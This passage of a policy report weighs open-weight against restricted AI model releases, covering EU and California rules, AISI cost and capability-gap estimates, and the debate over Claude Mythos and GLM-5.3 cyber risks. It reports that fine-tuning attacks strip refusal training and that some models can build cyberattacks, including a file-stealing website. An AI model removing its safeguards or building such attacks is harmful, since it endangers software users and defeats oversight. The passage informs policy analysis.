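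The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, deals with tampering more directly. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that are robust enough against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model. It also calls for evaluations that match what realistic attackers could get out of the model, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss comes close to this. The provision on safeguards is difficult to satisfy with refusal training, since independent tests have found no version of it that withstands serious fine-tuning. A provider whose model would be dangerous without refusals would have to remove the dangerous knowledge, if that is possible, or keep the weights private.

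American rules also concentrate on the original developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including their own later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents. Someone who downloads a frontier model and briefly fine-tunes it seems to fall outside the law, because brief fine-tuning takes far fewer operations. At the federal level, CAISI tests open-weight models from abroad as well as American ones. Companies can learn from published tests what a model can do, but the tests don't restrict people who have already downloaded it.

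### The case for open release and the case for restricting it

Open-weight models have advantages that hosted models can't fully match. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own work and rely on them not to change. It adds that some safety research needs access to the weights. Most of the experiments on where refusal is located and how it fails would have been impossible without that access. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers, but they also help small organizations that need to test their own defences.

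Open models also have a political justification, and Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason for them is to prevent a mass concentration of power. The permanence of a release is part of this benefit, because a company that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one, or change it in ways its users dislike. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the case in national terms in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), where he calls for removing hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete.

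The main argument for restricting releases is that a mistaken release is permanent. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can limit it the same day, but once a model's weights are public, everyone has to adapt to its existence. AISI therefore describes the release of a highly capable model as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. This argument applies only to models whose capabilities would be dangerous without safeguards.

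There is little public evidence of how much harm open models have caused. In October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, had become an open-weight model in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that not much seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software.

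A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because attacks take time to prepare and victims don't always report them. Nor is the wave of vulnerabilities strong evidence of harm from open models, since defenders with closed models are also finding and reporting many flaws. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Lambert describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built a website that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

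Supporters of open release also argue that restricting one model achieves little when others with similar abilities are available. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes this argument about the restrictions on Claude Mythos. That is a good reason not to expect restrictions to keep a capability out of circulation, but a temporary restriction can still be useful. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models.

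AISI's cybersecurity tests suggest that such a head start lasts 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released that much earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with partners for two weeks before publishing it, which added very little to that time.
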